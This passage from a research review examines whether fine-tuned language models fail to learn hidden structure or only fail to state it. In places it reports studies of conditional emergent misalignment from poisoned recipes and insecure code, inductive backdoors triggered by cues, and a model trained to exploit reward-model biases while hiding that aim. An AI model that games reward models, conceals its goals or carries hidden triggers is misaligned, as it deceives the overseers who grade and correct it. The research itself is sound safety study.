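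Models can also find a label that nobody put there on purpose. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes that were mostly harmless, except that the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. Earlier research had shown that training on such narrowly harmful data can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to general questions. But 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were harmful when the user asked about making a quick buck in the maritime industry.

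These models had used the subject of the recipe to separate the two kinds of data, and then applied the same division in conversations unrelated to cooking. The same happened when Dubiński and colleagues mixed code containing security flaws with ordinary helpful conversations. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers 22.3% of the time if instructed to format its answer as Python text. Without that instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4% even with 90% insecure code.

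Before the first output, a document in Mixture of Functions contains no cue to which function it uses, because the instruction and the input are equally likely under both functions. Mixtures in real training data often do contain cues that a model can use to separate them, because documents from different sources tend to differ in subject, format or style.

A small share of incorrect training data can change a model internally before it affects the model's answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined models trained on about 6,000 examples each, with different mixtures of correct and incorrect data. It reports that an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona" became more active when only 5% of the data was incorrect. Harmful answers appeared only when the incorrect share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%, so testing the answers alone would not have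 detected the 5% share.

The clearest evidence that a model can hold two contradictory rules comes from much smaller models trained from scratch. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained them on maths problems, half with correct solutions and half with solutions that followed one consistent wrong rule. On new problems, models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave the correct solution between 49% and 51% of the combined probability of the correct and wrong solutions. The models gave each rule about the weight it had in the training data.

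When the wrong solutions instead contained random errors, the correct solution did better, with about 55% to 57% against all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. Training therefore filters out unpredictable errors more easily than a consistent wrong rule. But in Krestnikov's data, one consistent wrong rule, constructed differently, did lose some of its share to the correct rule, so consistency alone doesn't guarantee that a rule keeps its share.

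These experiments measured what the models did or what was active inside them. They didn't test whether a model could say that its training data came from two sources, or describe both, which GPT-3.5 had trouble doing.

### The missing name, the second function or the question?

Mixture of Functions differs from the Functions task in at least three ways that could explain the poor scores. The functions have no names, the model has to report two of them at once, and only the exact pair counts as correct.

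The missing name isn't very convincing as the main cause, although the task was meant to test that explanation. Models can infer other things that have no invented name. Fine-tuned models can describe the behaviour they were trained to display, which *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) counts as the same ability. The latent there is the model's own behaviour, so a question can refer to it without a code name. Treutlein and colleagues also point out that their mixture task still relies on the model connecting what it learns with a particular prompt format. If fine-tuning mostly links a prompt to a concept the model already has, a phrase like "Map the input to the output" could serve much the same purpose as a name.

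The almost perfect training scores and the later experiments suggest that the model can learn two rules at once well enough to predict outputs, but it could still have trouble reporting both. Every training document comes from just one function, so once the model has produced the first output, the other function no longer matters for that document. The model might also settle on one function when it answers a reflection question. It would then give only one of the two correct letters and score zero.

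Some evidence suggests that the questions themselves were hard for GPT-3.5. In one test, the model without fine-tuning received 10, 100 or 200 of the documents in its prompt, followed by the same questions. It beat the baseline on most of them but did worse overall than the fine-tuned models, and its scores fell as the number of documents rose. Because the documents were in the prompt, its low scores can't be due to a failure to store the functions. However, the long prompts may have confused it, and it had to answer without reasoning in writing.

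GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the questions, although it was no better at the training task. This also suggests that the trouble lay less in fitting the documents than in getting from there to an answer, but it doesn't separate the three explanations. To do that, researchers would have to change one thing at a time:

| Change | Explanation that a large improvement would support |
|---|---|
| Put the same invented name in every document, whichever function produced it | The missing name |
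| Train on one unnamed function, and ask which of the five it is | Having two functions to report |
| Ask about each function separately, with a yes or no answer | The demand for the exact pair |

The name in the first change has to refer to the whole mixture. If each function had its own name, the names would also show which function produced each document, so a higher score could be due either to having a name or to no longer having an unlabelled mixture. Training on a single function raises the chance of a correct guess from 10% to 20%, so researchers should compare margins over guessing rather than raw scores.

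Separate yes-or-no questions are the easiest of these tests to run because they require no new fine-tuning. Their scores should be compared with a baseline from models trained on other pairs, since a model might answer yes to everything. An even simpler check would be to count how often the original answers contained one of the two correct functions and nothing else. If this was common, GPT-3.5 had learned more about the mixture than its score reflects.

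## Has the model failed to learn the structure, or only to state it?

In one fine-tuning run, GPT-3.5 defined a function as 3.5x when its true rule was 1.75x. The model may not have learned the factor 1.75 in any form, which would be a learning failure. Or it may multiply by 1.75 correctly whenever it predicts an output and go wrong only when it describes the rule, which would be a statement failure.

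A statement failure doesn't hide the rule, since anyone could ask the model for f(100), get 175, and work it out.

### What each explanation predicts

Both explanations predict the wrong definition, so only other tests can separate them:

| Test | Learning failure | Statement failure |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for inputs outside the training range | Mostly wrong | Mostly right |
| Other questions that need the rule, such as running the function backwards | Mostly wrong | Often right |
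| Outputs compared with the model's own stated definition | May match | Don't match |
| A tool that reads the model's weights or activations | Finds nothing | May find the rule |

The last test can show that the model learned the rule, but not that it didn't, because a poor tool may miss a rule that is there.

A correct statement is easier to interpret than a wrong one. When a fine-tuned model names the right city, it probably learned the city during fine-tuning. It could in principle have only memorised the training documents and worked out the answer from them when asked. Treutlein and colleagues think this is unlikely, because GPT-3.5 essentially failed on Locations and Coins when the documents were in its prompt. A model that can't infer a city from documents in its prompt probably can't infer it from documents it has to recall in a single pass through its layers.

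### Functions that a model can compute but not define

After the paper came out, Treutlein checked whether the models that were best at extending a function were also best at defining it. Across combinations of run and function, the correlation between accuracy on inputs outside the training range and the probability of a correct definition was only about 0.16, so differences in one score account for less than 3% of the variation in the other (0.16² ≈ 0.026).

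If learning failures caused most of the wrong definitions, the functions that a model couldn't define would mostly be the ones it couldn't extend, and the correlation would probably be much higher. So the result favours statement failures. But it doesn't show that stating a rule is independent of having learned it. Ten runs with 19 functions each give 190 combinations, and they might have looked like this (the numbers are invented):

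| | Defined correctly | Not defined correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Extended correctly | 92 | 93 |
| Not extended correctly | 0 | 5 |

In this table, no model defines a function that it can't extend, so stating the rule depends completely on having learned it. The correlation is still just 0.16, because the models fail to extend a function in only five cases. The real scores are percentages rather than yes or no, but they may have been similarly lopsided. Treutlein had to pick out a case with imperfect accuracy outside the training range to examine one, which suggests that perfect scores were common.

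The correlation also mixes functions that are easy to extend beyond the training range with functions that are hard to extend. One of the 19 functions tests whether x is at least 3. Outside the training range, the answer is "True" for every positive number and "False" for every negative one, so a model can get all of these inputs right without knowing that the threshold is 3. Extending 1.75x, by contrast, requires a new multiplication for each input. Comparing different runs on the same function would avoid this problem.

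190 combinations is not a large sample. Even if they were all independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.30, and the real uncertainty is larger because combinations from the same run or function are related.

Treutlein examined one case more closely, and it is better evidence than the correlation. In one GPT-3.5 run on the function 1.75x, the model scored 82% on inputs outside the training range, where a lookup table of the training examples would have been useless. Its outputs were good within the range and went wrong mainly below it.

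Yet the model couldn't define the function. Treutlein posted 21 of its replies. Eleven multiplied the input by a constant, but the constant was never 1.75. The most common were 2 and 3.5, with three replies each, and two replies had constants above 15. Six replies were the text that Python displays for a function object, three were empty, and one was just the number 2.25. (The function's random name in this run was "xftybj", so names beginning with "py" were not the only ones to get the function-object text.)

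The model might still have been computing with one of its wrong definitions. Treutlein tested this by comparing the model's outputs with the definitions it had given. The outputs fit those definitions much less well than they fit 1.75x. A model that used 2x or 3.5x would almost never have been right. For an input of 120, for example, those definitions give 240 and 420, while the correct output is 210.

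This was a statement failure, because the model had learned a rule that gave the right output for about four in five new inputs, but its descriptions had little to do with that rule. The example is only one function in one run, and Treutlein chose it because its accuracy was imperfect, so it shows that statement failures happen but not how many of the wrong definitions they explain.

### Coins, scored against what the models had learned

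In the Coins task, the models had learned exaggerated probabilities, such as a 97% chance of heads for a coin that landed heads 80% of the time. Their wrong answers about the coins could therefore mean either that they couldn't report what they had learned or that they accurately reported something they had learned incorrectly.

Treutlein and colleagues tried to find out by rescoring the models' answers against the chances of heads the models had learned (3%, 17%, 50%, 82% and 97%) instead of the true ones (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 80%). If the models had learned the wrong chances but were reporting them accurately, their scores should have gone up.

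Scores on the open question, in which the model writes a Python class that includes the coin's chance of heads, rose for GPT-4 but fell for GPT-3.5. Scores on the question of whether 70 or 80 heads was more likely didn't change for either model. The authors call these results inconclusive.

The rise for GPT-4 suggests that some of its wrong answers accurately reflected what it had learned. The rise could also explain why GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 under the original scoring, a result that surprised the authors.

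The fall for GPT-3.5 is harder to interpret, partly because the rescoring made the test stricter. An answer counts as correct if it is within 0.1 of the target. For a target of 0.8, anything from 0.7 to 0.9 is correct, a range of 0.2. For a target of 0.97, only answers from 0.87 to 1 are correct, a range of 0.13, because a probability can't be higher than 1.

A model that had learned only which side a coin favours would also lose points. It might give a conventional number like 0.75 for any coin that favours heads. That is within 0.1 of both true values (0.7 and 0.8) but only one of the learned values (0.82). So GPT-3.5's lower score is roughly what we would expect if it had learned the direction of the bias but not its size.

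This might not be a statement failure in the same sense as with 1.75x. The factor 1.75 has to enter the model's calculation somehow, but the 97% may exist only as a tendency to print "H". To report the 97%, the model would have to describe its own tendency rather than look up a stored number.

A more informative test would compare the number each model outputs with the probability it assigns to heads. If the two are correlated across the 24 runs, GPT-3.5 has some access to what it learned, even if the numbers it outputs are inaccurate.

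### Preferences that depend on a cue

In other experiments, researchers ask models directly to describe their own behaviour. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on choices between a risky option and a safe one, without labelling either. A model trained to always take the risky option could afterwards report that it was risk-seeking. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues say this kind of self-report sometimes works but is unreliable.

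Betley and colleagues also used a harder version, in which the model takes risks only if the prompt contains a certain cue and plays safe otherwise. The latent is now a conditional rule, and they tested whether the model can report that its behaviour depends on a cue.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* repeated both versions with Gemma 3 12B. The model could identify itself as risky or safe when the preference was unconditional. When the preference depended on a cue, it chose correctly in nearly 100% of new examples but did poorly when asked to report the dependence. It scored lower on this than it had before fine-tuning, and lower than Betley and colleagues' models.

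The high accuracy on new examples rules out the simplest learning failure, in which the model only memorises its training examples. Something in the model's weights must respond to the cue, since the model chose correctly both with and without it. But the new examples were of the same kind as the training examples, so this test is less demanding than asking for f(150) when the training inputs stop at 98.

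A conditional preference may be harder to report because the model has to describe what it would do in a different situation. A model that always takes risks has the same inclination when it answers the question as when it makes its choices, but a model that takes risks only after a cue may not have that inclination when the cue is absent. This is speculation, but it fits the contrast between the two versions in the same model. Betley and colleagues got better results, which suggests that the difficulty varies across models and training methods.

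### Reading the latent out of the model

Several groups have used methods other than the model's unaided answer to find what fine-tuning changed. One method is to train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, that makes fine-tuned models describe what they have learned. The researchers fine-tune many copies of a model, each on something different, and train a single adapter across all of them to produce the correct description of each copy. They then attach the adapter to fine-tuned copies that were not used to train it.

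Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* on a task that closely resembles inductive out-of-context reasoning. They took a headline, such as one about a dragon boat race in Vancouver, and had another model write 100 different news stories based on it, none of which contained the headline as a sentence. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on these stories and then asked it which headline it had been trained on. They did this for 8,860 headlines and set aside 100 of them for testing.

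Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 1.00 on a five-point scale without the adapter and 4.22 with it. The fine-tuned model could also write a new story about the event, and a second model could guess the headline from that story, though it sometimes included extra details. So the original low score came from a failure to state what the model had learned. But the task requires less inference than Locations does, because each story contains most of the headline's content, while a single distance gives very little information about a city.

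Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters on a wider range of behaviours, such as always choosing the cheapest home. Without an adapter, Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion, 4 billion and 14 billion parameters each described fewer than 10% of the behaviours correctly. With one, the smallest model described 37.7% correctly and the largest 77.3%. None of the tested behaviours had appeared in the adapter's training.

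The adapter may only have helped the models state what they had already learned, or it may have learned to decode traces that the models could never have put into words themselves. In the second case, the information would still have been in the weights, but it would be a stretch to say that the models had originally failed only to state it.

Shenoy and colleagues argue that the adapter brings out an ability the model already has, because very small adapters work too. Adding a single fixed vector at one layer of the 14-billion-parameter model made correct descriptions 2.38 times as frequent. A single vector is probably too small to encode much of a decoder, so this is decent evidence that some of the ability was already in the model. But if the starting rate was below 10% here as well, the vector raised it to 24% at most. Most behaviours required a larger adapter, and for those the objection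 that the adapter itself does the decoding still applies.

The adapters also produce many false reports. They tend to describe behaviours from their training even when attached to a model that has none of them. This makes any single report hard to trust, but it can't explain the 77.3%, because that test used new behaviours and repeating ones from training would give wrong answers.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to answer questions about the first model's activations, the numbers the first model computes while it processes a text. The second model never saw activations from a fine-tuned model during training, so it can't have learned a special way to decode what fine-tuning changes.

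One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", that never appeared in its training data. A second model, which read their activations, named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. So in at least some cases, the activations contained a word that the training data only hinted at. But researchers had trained these models to keep the word secret, so their silence is not an example of a model trying and failing to state what it has inferred.

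Adapters have not worked for naming the cue that triggers a behavior. In another experiment by Goel and colleagues, a model brought up a hidden topic, such as basketball, only if the prompt began with a code starting with three particular digits. An adapter could name the topic, scoring 4.76 out of 5 on Qwen3-4B, compared with 1.21 for the model without it. But an adapter trained to name the three digits failed all 100 tests on each of five models. Random guessing would be right about once in 1,000 tries.

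The digits must have left a trace in the weights, because the model responded differently to them. Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a cue may be harder than finding the behaviour it triggers. They compare the model to a program that prints "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored string. Anyone who reads the program can see that it can print "yes", but not which input makes it do so. This would also fit Gemma's difficulty in reporting that its preference depended on a cue, although that task was easier because Gemma didn't have to name the cue.

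An adapter can also get a model to report many separate behaviours without reporting what connects them. Shenoy and colleagues tested a model that researchers had trained to exploit 52 biases of a reward model, a program that grades a model's answers. The model admitted to 16 of the 52 behaviours with the adapter and two without it. It never said that all of them were aimed at getting high scores from the reward model. Its training had also taught it to hide this aim, so this case, too, leaves unclear whether the model failed to learn the structure or only to state it.

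An adapter for one kind of latent may not work for another. When Goel and colleagues used their topic adapter on the models trained on news stories, Qwen3-4B scored only 1.25. None of the three papers applied its tool to Functions, Locations or Coins, so the results don't show whether a tool could find the number 5 in a model that describes x + 5 as x + 2. Research on such tools has continued. *Imprint Reader* (2026) focuses on specific changes in facts and behaviour, and *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) focuses on changes that researchers didn't make on purpose.

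Even if a tool found the number, the model might not be able to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models long sequences of words that followed a path through a hidden grid. The models' activations came to reflect the grid's layout, but the models mostly couldn't use it to solve simple tasks in the same prompt.

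### Which failures are failures of statement?

When a model applies a structure correctly to new material but can't describe it, there is good evidence that it has failed only to state the structure. This was true of 1.75x in the run that Treutlein examined, of the news headlines, and of Gemma's cue-dependent preference. It is also at least partly true of the invented agents from *Self-Interpretability*, where GPT-4o's choices followed the hidden weights much more closely than its reports did.

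The exaggerated coin probabilities are a learning failure, but whether GPT-3.5 could report the probabilities it did learn remains open.

GPT-3.5 mistook the hidden city, Ankara, for Istanbul. Treutlein and colleagues describe this as a bias that kept the model from learning the right city, but the wrong name alone doesn't show whether the model failed to learn the city's location or only failed to name it. Someone could test this by using several hundred of the model's distance predictions to estimate the hidden city's position. A position near Ankara would mean the model had learned the right place but attached the wrong name to it, while a position near Istanbul would mean it had learned the wrong place.

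The poor answers in Mixture of Functions also don't show whether GPT-3.5 failed to learn the structure or only to state it, even though its training scores were almost perfect. It saw each input with each function's output about 45 times, so it could have memorised two possible outputs for every input without learning either rule. Inputs outside the training range would be a better test.

For x + 5, the usual wrong answers show that the model had learned to add a small number, and a correct output for an input like 150 would show that it had learned the number was 5. The correlation of 0.16 combines all the functions, so it can't show whether the model had learned any particular one.

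## Why do some training runs succeed where others fail?

Two fine-tuning runs can start from the same model, use the same kind of data and settings, and still end with different abilities. The clearest case comes from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by Betley, Cocola and colleagues. They trained a model to imitate various US presidents, with a number inside a string of characters in each prompt determining which one. No document explained the connection. They then tested the model on numbers absent from training.

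A model can answer this test if it has inferred that the numbers follow the order in which the presidents held office, because it learned that order in pretraining. Memorising which number goes with which president isn't enough.

Some seeds succeeded and others failed. In the successful runs, accuracy on the new numbers jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the training data. The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training documents, showed no matching change.

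One possible explanation for the flat loss is that the model had already memorised the pairs by then. Memorised pairs predict the training documents as well as the general rule does, so switching to the rule would barely lower the loss. This would also explain why the outcome depends on the seed, because if training hardly favours either solution, small random differences between runs can decide which one the model learns.

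So researchers also can't tell from the training loss which runs have learned the rule or when to stop training. Anyone who stopped after the first epoch would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task at all.

Some of the older failures may have occurred because training stopped too early. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 trained for only one epoch on Functions, Locations, Mixture of Functions and Parity Learning. But the amount of repetition in an epoch varies, and a single epoch of Mixture of Functions already repeated each input-output pair dozens of times. Coins ran for four epochs and still produced badly exaggerated probabilities. Too little training could still explain the failures on some tasks, and a longer run would be an inexpensive way to test this.

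### Is this grokking?

The jump resembles grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022. In grokking, a small network learns its training examples perfectly but does no better than chance on new ones for thousands more steps, then suddenly gets almost all of them right.

In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a tiny model of 11,856 parameters to add two digits and give the last digit of the sum. Across ten seeds, the jump to generalization came anywhere from about epoch 320 to epoch 760. If he had stopped every run at epoch 500, some would have looked like failures, even though all of them eventually generalized.

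There are two reasons to doubt that the presidents model grokked. First, its jump came in the second epoch, which leaves little time between fitting the training data and generalising. Researchers usually consider a longer gap more typical of grokking, according to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025). Second, the same paper gives reason to doubt that grokking occurs naturally outside algorithmic tasks, since the known examples on other kinds of data depend on artificially large starting weights.

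The presidents task is partly algorithmic, so this objection isn't decisive. But the model had already learned far more before training began than the networks in grokking experiments. Ootani's network had to learn addition almost from scratch, while the presidents model had already learned the order of the presidents and perhaps only had to connect the number to it. That could happen much faster and by a different mechanism.

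*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports grokking in large language models, but with an adapted definition. The usual comparison of training and test accuracy makes little sense in pretraining, because the model trains on most of the text only about once and the tests differ in kind from that text. The presidents experiment is closer to the original grokking set-up because its test has the same form as its training data.

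The jump might also come from a gradual change inside the model. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that the softmax, the last step of the computation, which turns the model's internal scores into probabilities, can produce a sharp jump during fine-tuning. Suppose the score of the right answer starts 6 points below that of its only rival and rises steadily until it is 6 points above. The probability of the right answer then goes from 0.2% to 99.8%, but 76 percentage points of that rise come in the middle third of the training, when the gap moves from −2 to +2.

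Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found something similar in networks trained to tell whether the sum of a few bits in a long string is odd or even, without being told which bits count. Their analysis shows that the networks progressed gradually, but learning seemed abrupt because neither the loss nor the error rate reveals that progress.

If the presidents model also progressed gradually, some of the failed runs may have been partway to learning the rule when training ended. Plotting the probability of the right president for each run, instead of the accuracy, would help show whether they were.

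### What a seed can change

The random seed usually sets the order of the documents and the starting values of any newly added weights. In *Connecting the Dots* it also changed the code names and the sample of training data. Any of these could determine whether a run succeeds. Even runs that learn the same function can learn it in different ways. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* reports that the vectors Gemma learned in five runs were not very similar to each other.

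Using the same seed doesn't guarantee the same outcome either, at least in Ootani's tiny model. He ran 300 seeds twice, once with one processor thread and once with four. This changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. For 49 of the seeds, one run succeeded and the other failed, though the overall success rate was similar (74 successes with one thread, 81 with four). Ootani doesn't claim that models of ordinary size are this sensitive.

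Pretraining also has a random seed, which may matter more than the fine-tuning seed. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models on strings about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without ever giving the coordinates. This setup is much like the Locations task, but the evidence appears in pretraining. The models differed only in starting weights and data order. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, and the test examples mixed the two.

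The pretraining losses of all 278 models fell within a band of 5%, but their best accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%, and 216 of them never got clearly above chance. On new examples of the trained kind, the median accuracy was 89%, and models that never generalised did as well as models that did.

Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the models 14 times each. The fine-tuning seed made much difference only for models near the borderline between good and bad. If large models behave the same way, the split in the presidents experiment suggests that the model was only just able to learn the rule.

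That is very uncertain, because Yang and Park used six-layer models and an artificial task. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of ordinary language models with up to 410 million parameters and found them mostly consistent, with a few outliers. But it didn't study the models after fine-tuning on a hidden structure, and Yang and Park's models also looked alike until they were fine-tuned.

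All ten Functions runs in *Connecting the Dots* started from the same version of GPT-3.5, and so from a single pretraining run. Comparing them shows how much the result varies with the names, data and fine-tuning, but it can't show whether that pretraining run happened to make GPT-3.5 better or worse at the task than another would have.

### Names, wording and answer format

A run can also seem to fail because of details unrelated to the latent, such as the choice of code names. In the Functions task, Treutlein and colleagues used only names that their models split into exactly three tokens, to make them more alike, but some, such as those beginning with "py", still led to malformed answers. Each function had one name per run and there were ten runs, so one bad name could lower a function's average by up to 10 percentage points.

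The wording of the question mattered most in Mixture of Functions. Putting a sample document before each reflection question helped, even though it showed only three inputs with the outputs blanked out and gave no information about the functions. Without a name to refer to, a resemblance to the training prompts may be the only thing that connects the question to what the model has learned.

For the question about the largest or smallest possible output, the prompt included only one such input, because more tended to make the answers worse. So for the same fine-tuned models, this kind of hint helped with one question but, in larger amounts, hurt with another. The paper doesn't explain why, but the models may have lost track of which input the question referred to.

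Wording didn't always matter. In Coins, the authors tried two ways of asking whether a coin was biased and found no meaningful difference. Other phrasings of the choice between 0.7 and 0.8 also gave similar results. They tried many versions of the open question about a coin's probability, including a plain "What is the probability of coin KLS landing H?", and kept the request for a Python class because it seemed to work slightly better.

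Choosing the best of several wordings is reasonable if the aim is to show that a model can infer something, but it makes the scores a poor guide to how the model would answer an untuned question. A low score after many rewordings is stronger evidence of failure than a low score on the first wording tried.

The effect of answer format is easiest to see in Parity Learning. Its training documents all had 0 or 1 as the output, and the models overfitted to this. A model asked to print one of two English words depending on a variable's value, or to divide the value by 3, might reply with a digit. The authors therefore added practice questions to the prompt for four of the question types. These questions used other variables, whose values the prompt stated, so they showed the answer format without revealing anything about the hidden variables.

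Some invalid answers remained, and they can push a score below chance even if the model has learned the values. In an invented example, a question has two valid answers, "num_0" and "num_1", and a model gives the right one 32% of the time, the wrong one 8% of the time and a bare digit, which is invalid, 60% of the time. Its raw score is 32%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the valid answers, but 80% of its valid answers are right. Treutlein and colleagues therefore counted only valid answers in their overall comparisons for this task.

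How often a model gives its answer in the wrong form can depend on the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs that used the same fine-tuning configuration with different seeds to train a model to reason in Greek. All three models reasoned in Greek every time, but the share of replies missing the answer line that the prompt had asked for ranged from 3% to 41%. A researcher with only one of these runs could therefore have greatly underestimated or overestimated how often the configuration causes this problem.

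### How many failed runs are enough?

Treutlein and colleagues warn that their results for single functions "are subject to noise" and that a different set of runs might give different outcomes. They also say that performance has high variance and is sensitive to prompts, particularly in Mixture of Functions. That task had only one GPT-4 run per pair of functions, so it was impossible to tell whether a bad result came from a hard pair or an unlucky run.

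If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then n runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 30%, three runs all fail 0.7³ = 34% of the time, so three failures are unsurprising. Ten runs all fail only about 3% of the time.

A series of failures can also rule out some success rates. A common convention is to reject any rate that would produce n failures in a row less than 5% of the time. The highest rate not rejected is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

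| Runs, all failed | Chance of this if 30% of runs succeed | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% |
| 3 | 34% | 63% |
| 5 | 17% | 45% |
| 10 | 3% | 26% |
| 30 | 0.002% | 10% |

A single failed run is very weak evidence that a model can't infer the latent. Even ten failures don't rule out a success rate of one in four. This matters to a developer who has deleted a hazardous fact and hopes the model won't reconstruct it, because the developer may train the final model only once, and that run could be one that reconstructs the fact.

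Comparing two conditions also takes many runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates that it would need about 11 seeds per condition to confirm its largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, and about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 points. These estimates are uncertain because they assume a standard deviation of 4.4 points between seeds. That figure comes from only three runs, and the true value could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

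More runs help only if the model has a reasonable chance of generalising under the chosen settings. In one of Ootani's tasks, the model had to multiply two pairs of digits, add the products and give the last digit. None of ten runs generalised when the training data contained about 8% of all possible inputs, but all five runs did when it contained 40%. Taken alone, the ten failures would have been good evidence about training on 8% of the inputs but very misleading about what the model could learn.

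### Averages that hide a split

If ten runs average 30%, all of them could have scored about 30%, which would mean every model has a weak grasp of the latent. But three could instead have scored 100% and seven 0%, which would mean three models have inferred the latent completely and none performs close to the average.

Error bars can show that results varied between runs, but not whether each run either succeeded or failed outright. *Connecting the Dots* reports 90% confidence intervals obtained by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random sets from the actual runs and measuring how much the average changes. For three perfect runs and seven complete failures, the interval would be roughly 10% to 50%, even though no run scored in that range.

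When the average is near 0% or 100%, most runs must have scored close to it. Nearly every run must therefore have failed almost completely on x + 5, but the 65% average for x − 1 could come from similar scores across runs or from a mix of successes and failures.

Language model training runs can split this way. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 80 copies of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B and replaced part of each copy's last layers with random weights. They then trained the copies on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the data, the copies fell into two groups. One group had an accuracy near 0% because its models hadn't learned to answer in multiple-choice form. The other scored at least 25%, which is the accuracy expected from guessing.

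With 5% questions, nearly all the copies were in the failing group. Above 20%, every copy scored around or above the guessing level. So the seed determined the outcome only in a middle range, where the data were just about sufficient. This pattern resembles that of the borderline models in Yang and Park's experiment. It suggests that a researcher who finds a split should first try more data.

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the two groups came from the scoring, since accuracy treats a near miss as a complete failure. They repeated the analysis using the loss on the test questions, which changes smoothly, and still found the two groups. The experiment tested answer format and general knowledge rather than a hidden latent, but the warning about averages applies to hidden latents too.

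### What a report of failure should include

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) is a short negative report that leaves much open. Terry fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct once on 99 answers naming favourite sports teams from the American South, and once on 98 answers naming teams from coastal states. He expected the first model to become more conservative and the second more liberal. On nine political questions, the two models mostly answered alike, and Terry concluded that his hypothesis was false.

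With one run per dataset, this conclusion is too strong. If such training shifted a model's politics in the expected direction in 30% of runs, there would be a 49% chance that neither run showed the effect. Each question also had only one wording, and Terry himself suggests that different prompts or training settings might give a clearer pattern. He also didn't ask the models what the teams had in common, so we can't tell whether they failed to infer the region or inferred it without any effect on their politics.

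Ootani recommends reporting success rates over many seeds, keeping the computing environment fixed, and using the same seeds for any two conditions under comparison. For claims that a model can't infer a latent, a useful report would also contain:

- the score of every run, with a note of what differed between runs (names, data sample, order, starting weights);
- the training score, and test scores at several points during training, so that readers can see whether a run was still improving when it stopped;
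- every wording of the question that the researchers tried, including the ones they dropped;
- the share of invalid answers and refusals, separately from wrong answers;
- results with more data or longer training, if the first runs all failed;
- an easier latent that the model does infer under the same conditions, which shows that the set-up can detect a success.

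## Do stronger base models fail less?

Most of the failures described so far are GPT-3.5's, and a stronger base model (the model that researchers fine-tune) might have no trouble with x + 5 or Ankara. "Stronger" can mean that a model has more parameters, that it saw more text in pretraining, or that it is newer and does better on most tests. Few experiments separate these, and their results conflict.

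### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2024

Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned both models on four of their five tasks, with the same training data and settings. For each task they averaged the scores on all the questions about the hidden structure, and GPT-4 scored higher on all four.

| Task | GPT-3.5 runs | GPT-4 runs | Did GPT-4 fit the training task better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 10 | 5 | Yes (error of about 180 km, against 280 km) |
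| Coins | 24 | 8 | No |
| Mixture of Functions | 20 | 10 | No |
| Parity Learning | 10 | 5 | No |

(One sentence in the paper's appendix gives the lead to GPT-3.5. The main text and the graphs contradict it, so it is almost certainly a slip.)

GPT-4 may have won on Locations just by predicting the training documents better, but that can't be the only reason it won on the last three tasks. Its errors on Locations are smaller than the typical error from mistaking Ankara for Istanbul (220 to 250 km), so it would have had more to gain than GPT-3.5 from telling the two cities apart. The paper describes this mistake only for GPT-3.5, so we don't know whether GPT-4 makes it too.

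In Mixture of Functions, GPT-4 could have learned more of the structure than GPT-3.5 even though both fit the training data equally well. GPT-3.5's training score was already almost perfect, so GPT-4 could hardly score higher.

GPT-4 could also have learned the same amount as GPT-3.5 from fine-tuning and been better at answering questions. In Coins, for example, a model may know that a coin favours heads and still not work out that it should bet 75 on heads rather than 25. Treutlein and colleagues attribute part of GPT-4's lead on Coins to better general reasoning. In preliminary experiments, GPT-4 also did better than GPT-3.5 on every task when the documents were in the prompt, so its advantage wasn't specific to what it had learned in fine-tuning.

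GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 at stating a coin's bias. Sorting the runs by how strongly they preferred 0.8 worked for all eight GPT-4 runs and 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 runs. This difference could easily be chance, because if GPT-4's true rate were also 22 in 24, all eight runs would still come out right about half the time. The comparison also leaves out Functions, so it is unknown whether GPT-4 would have defined x + 5.

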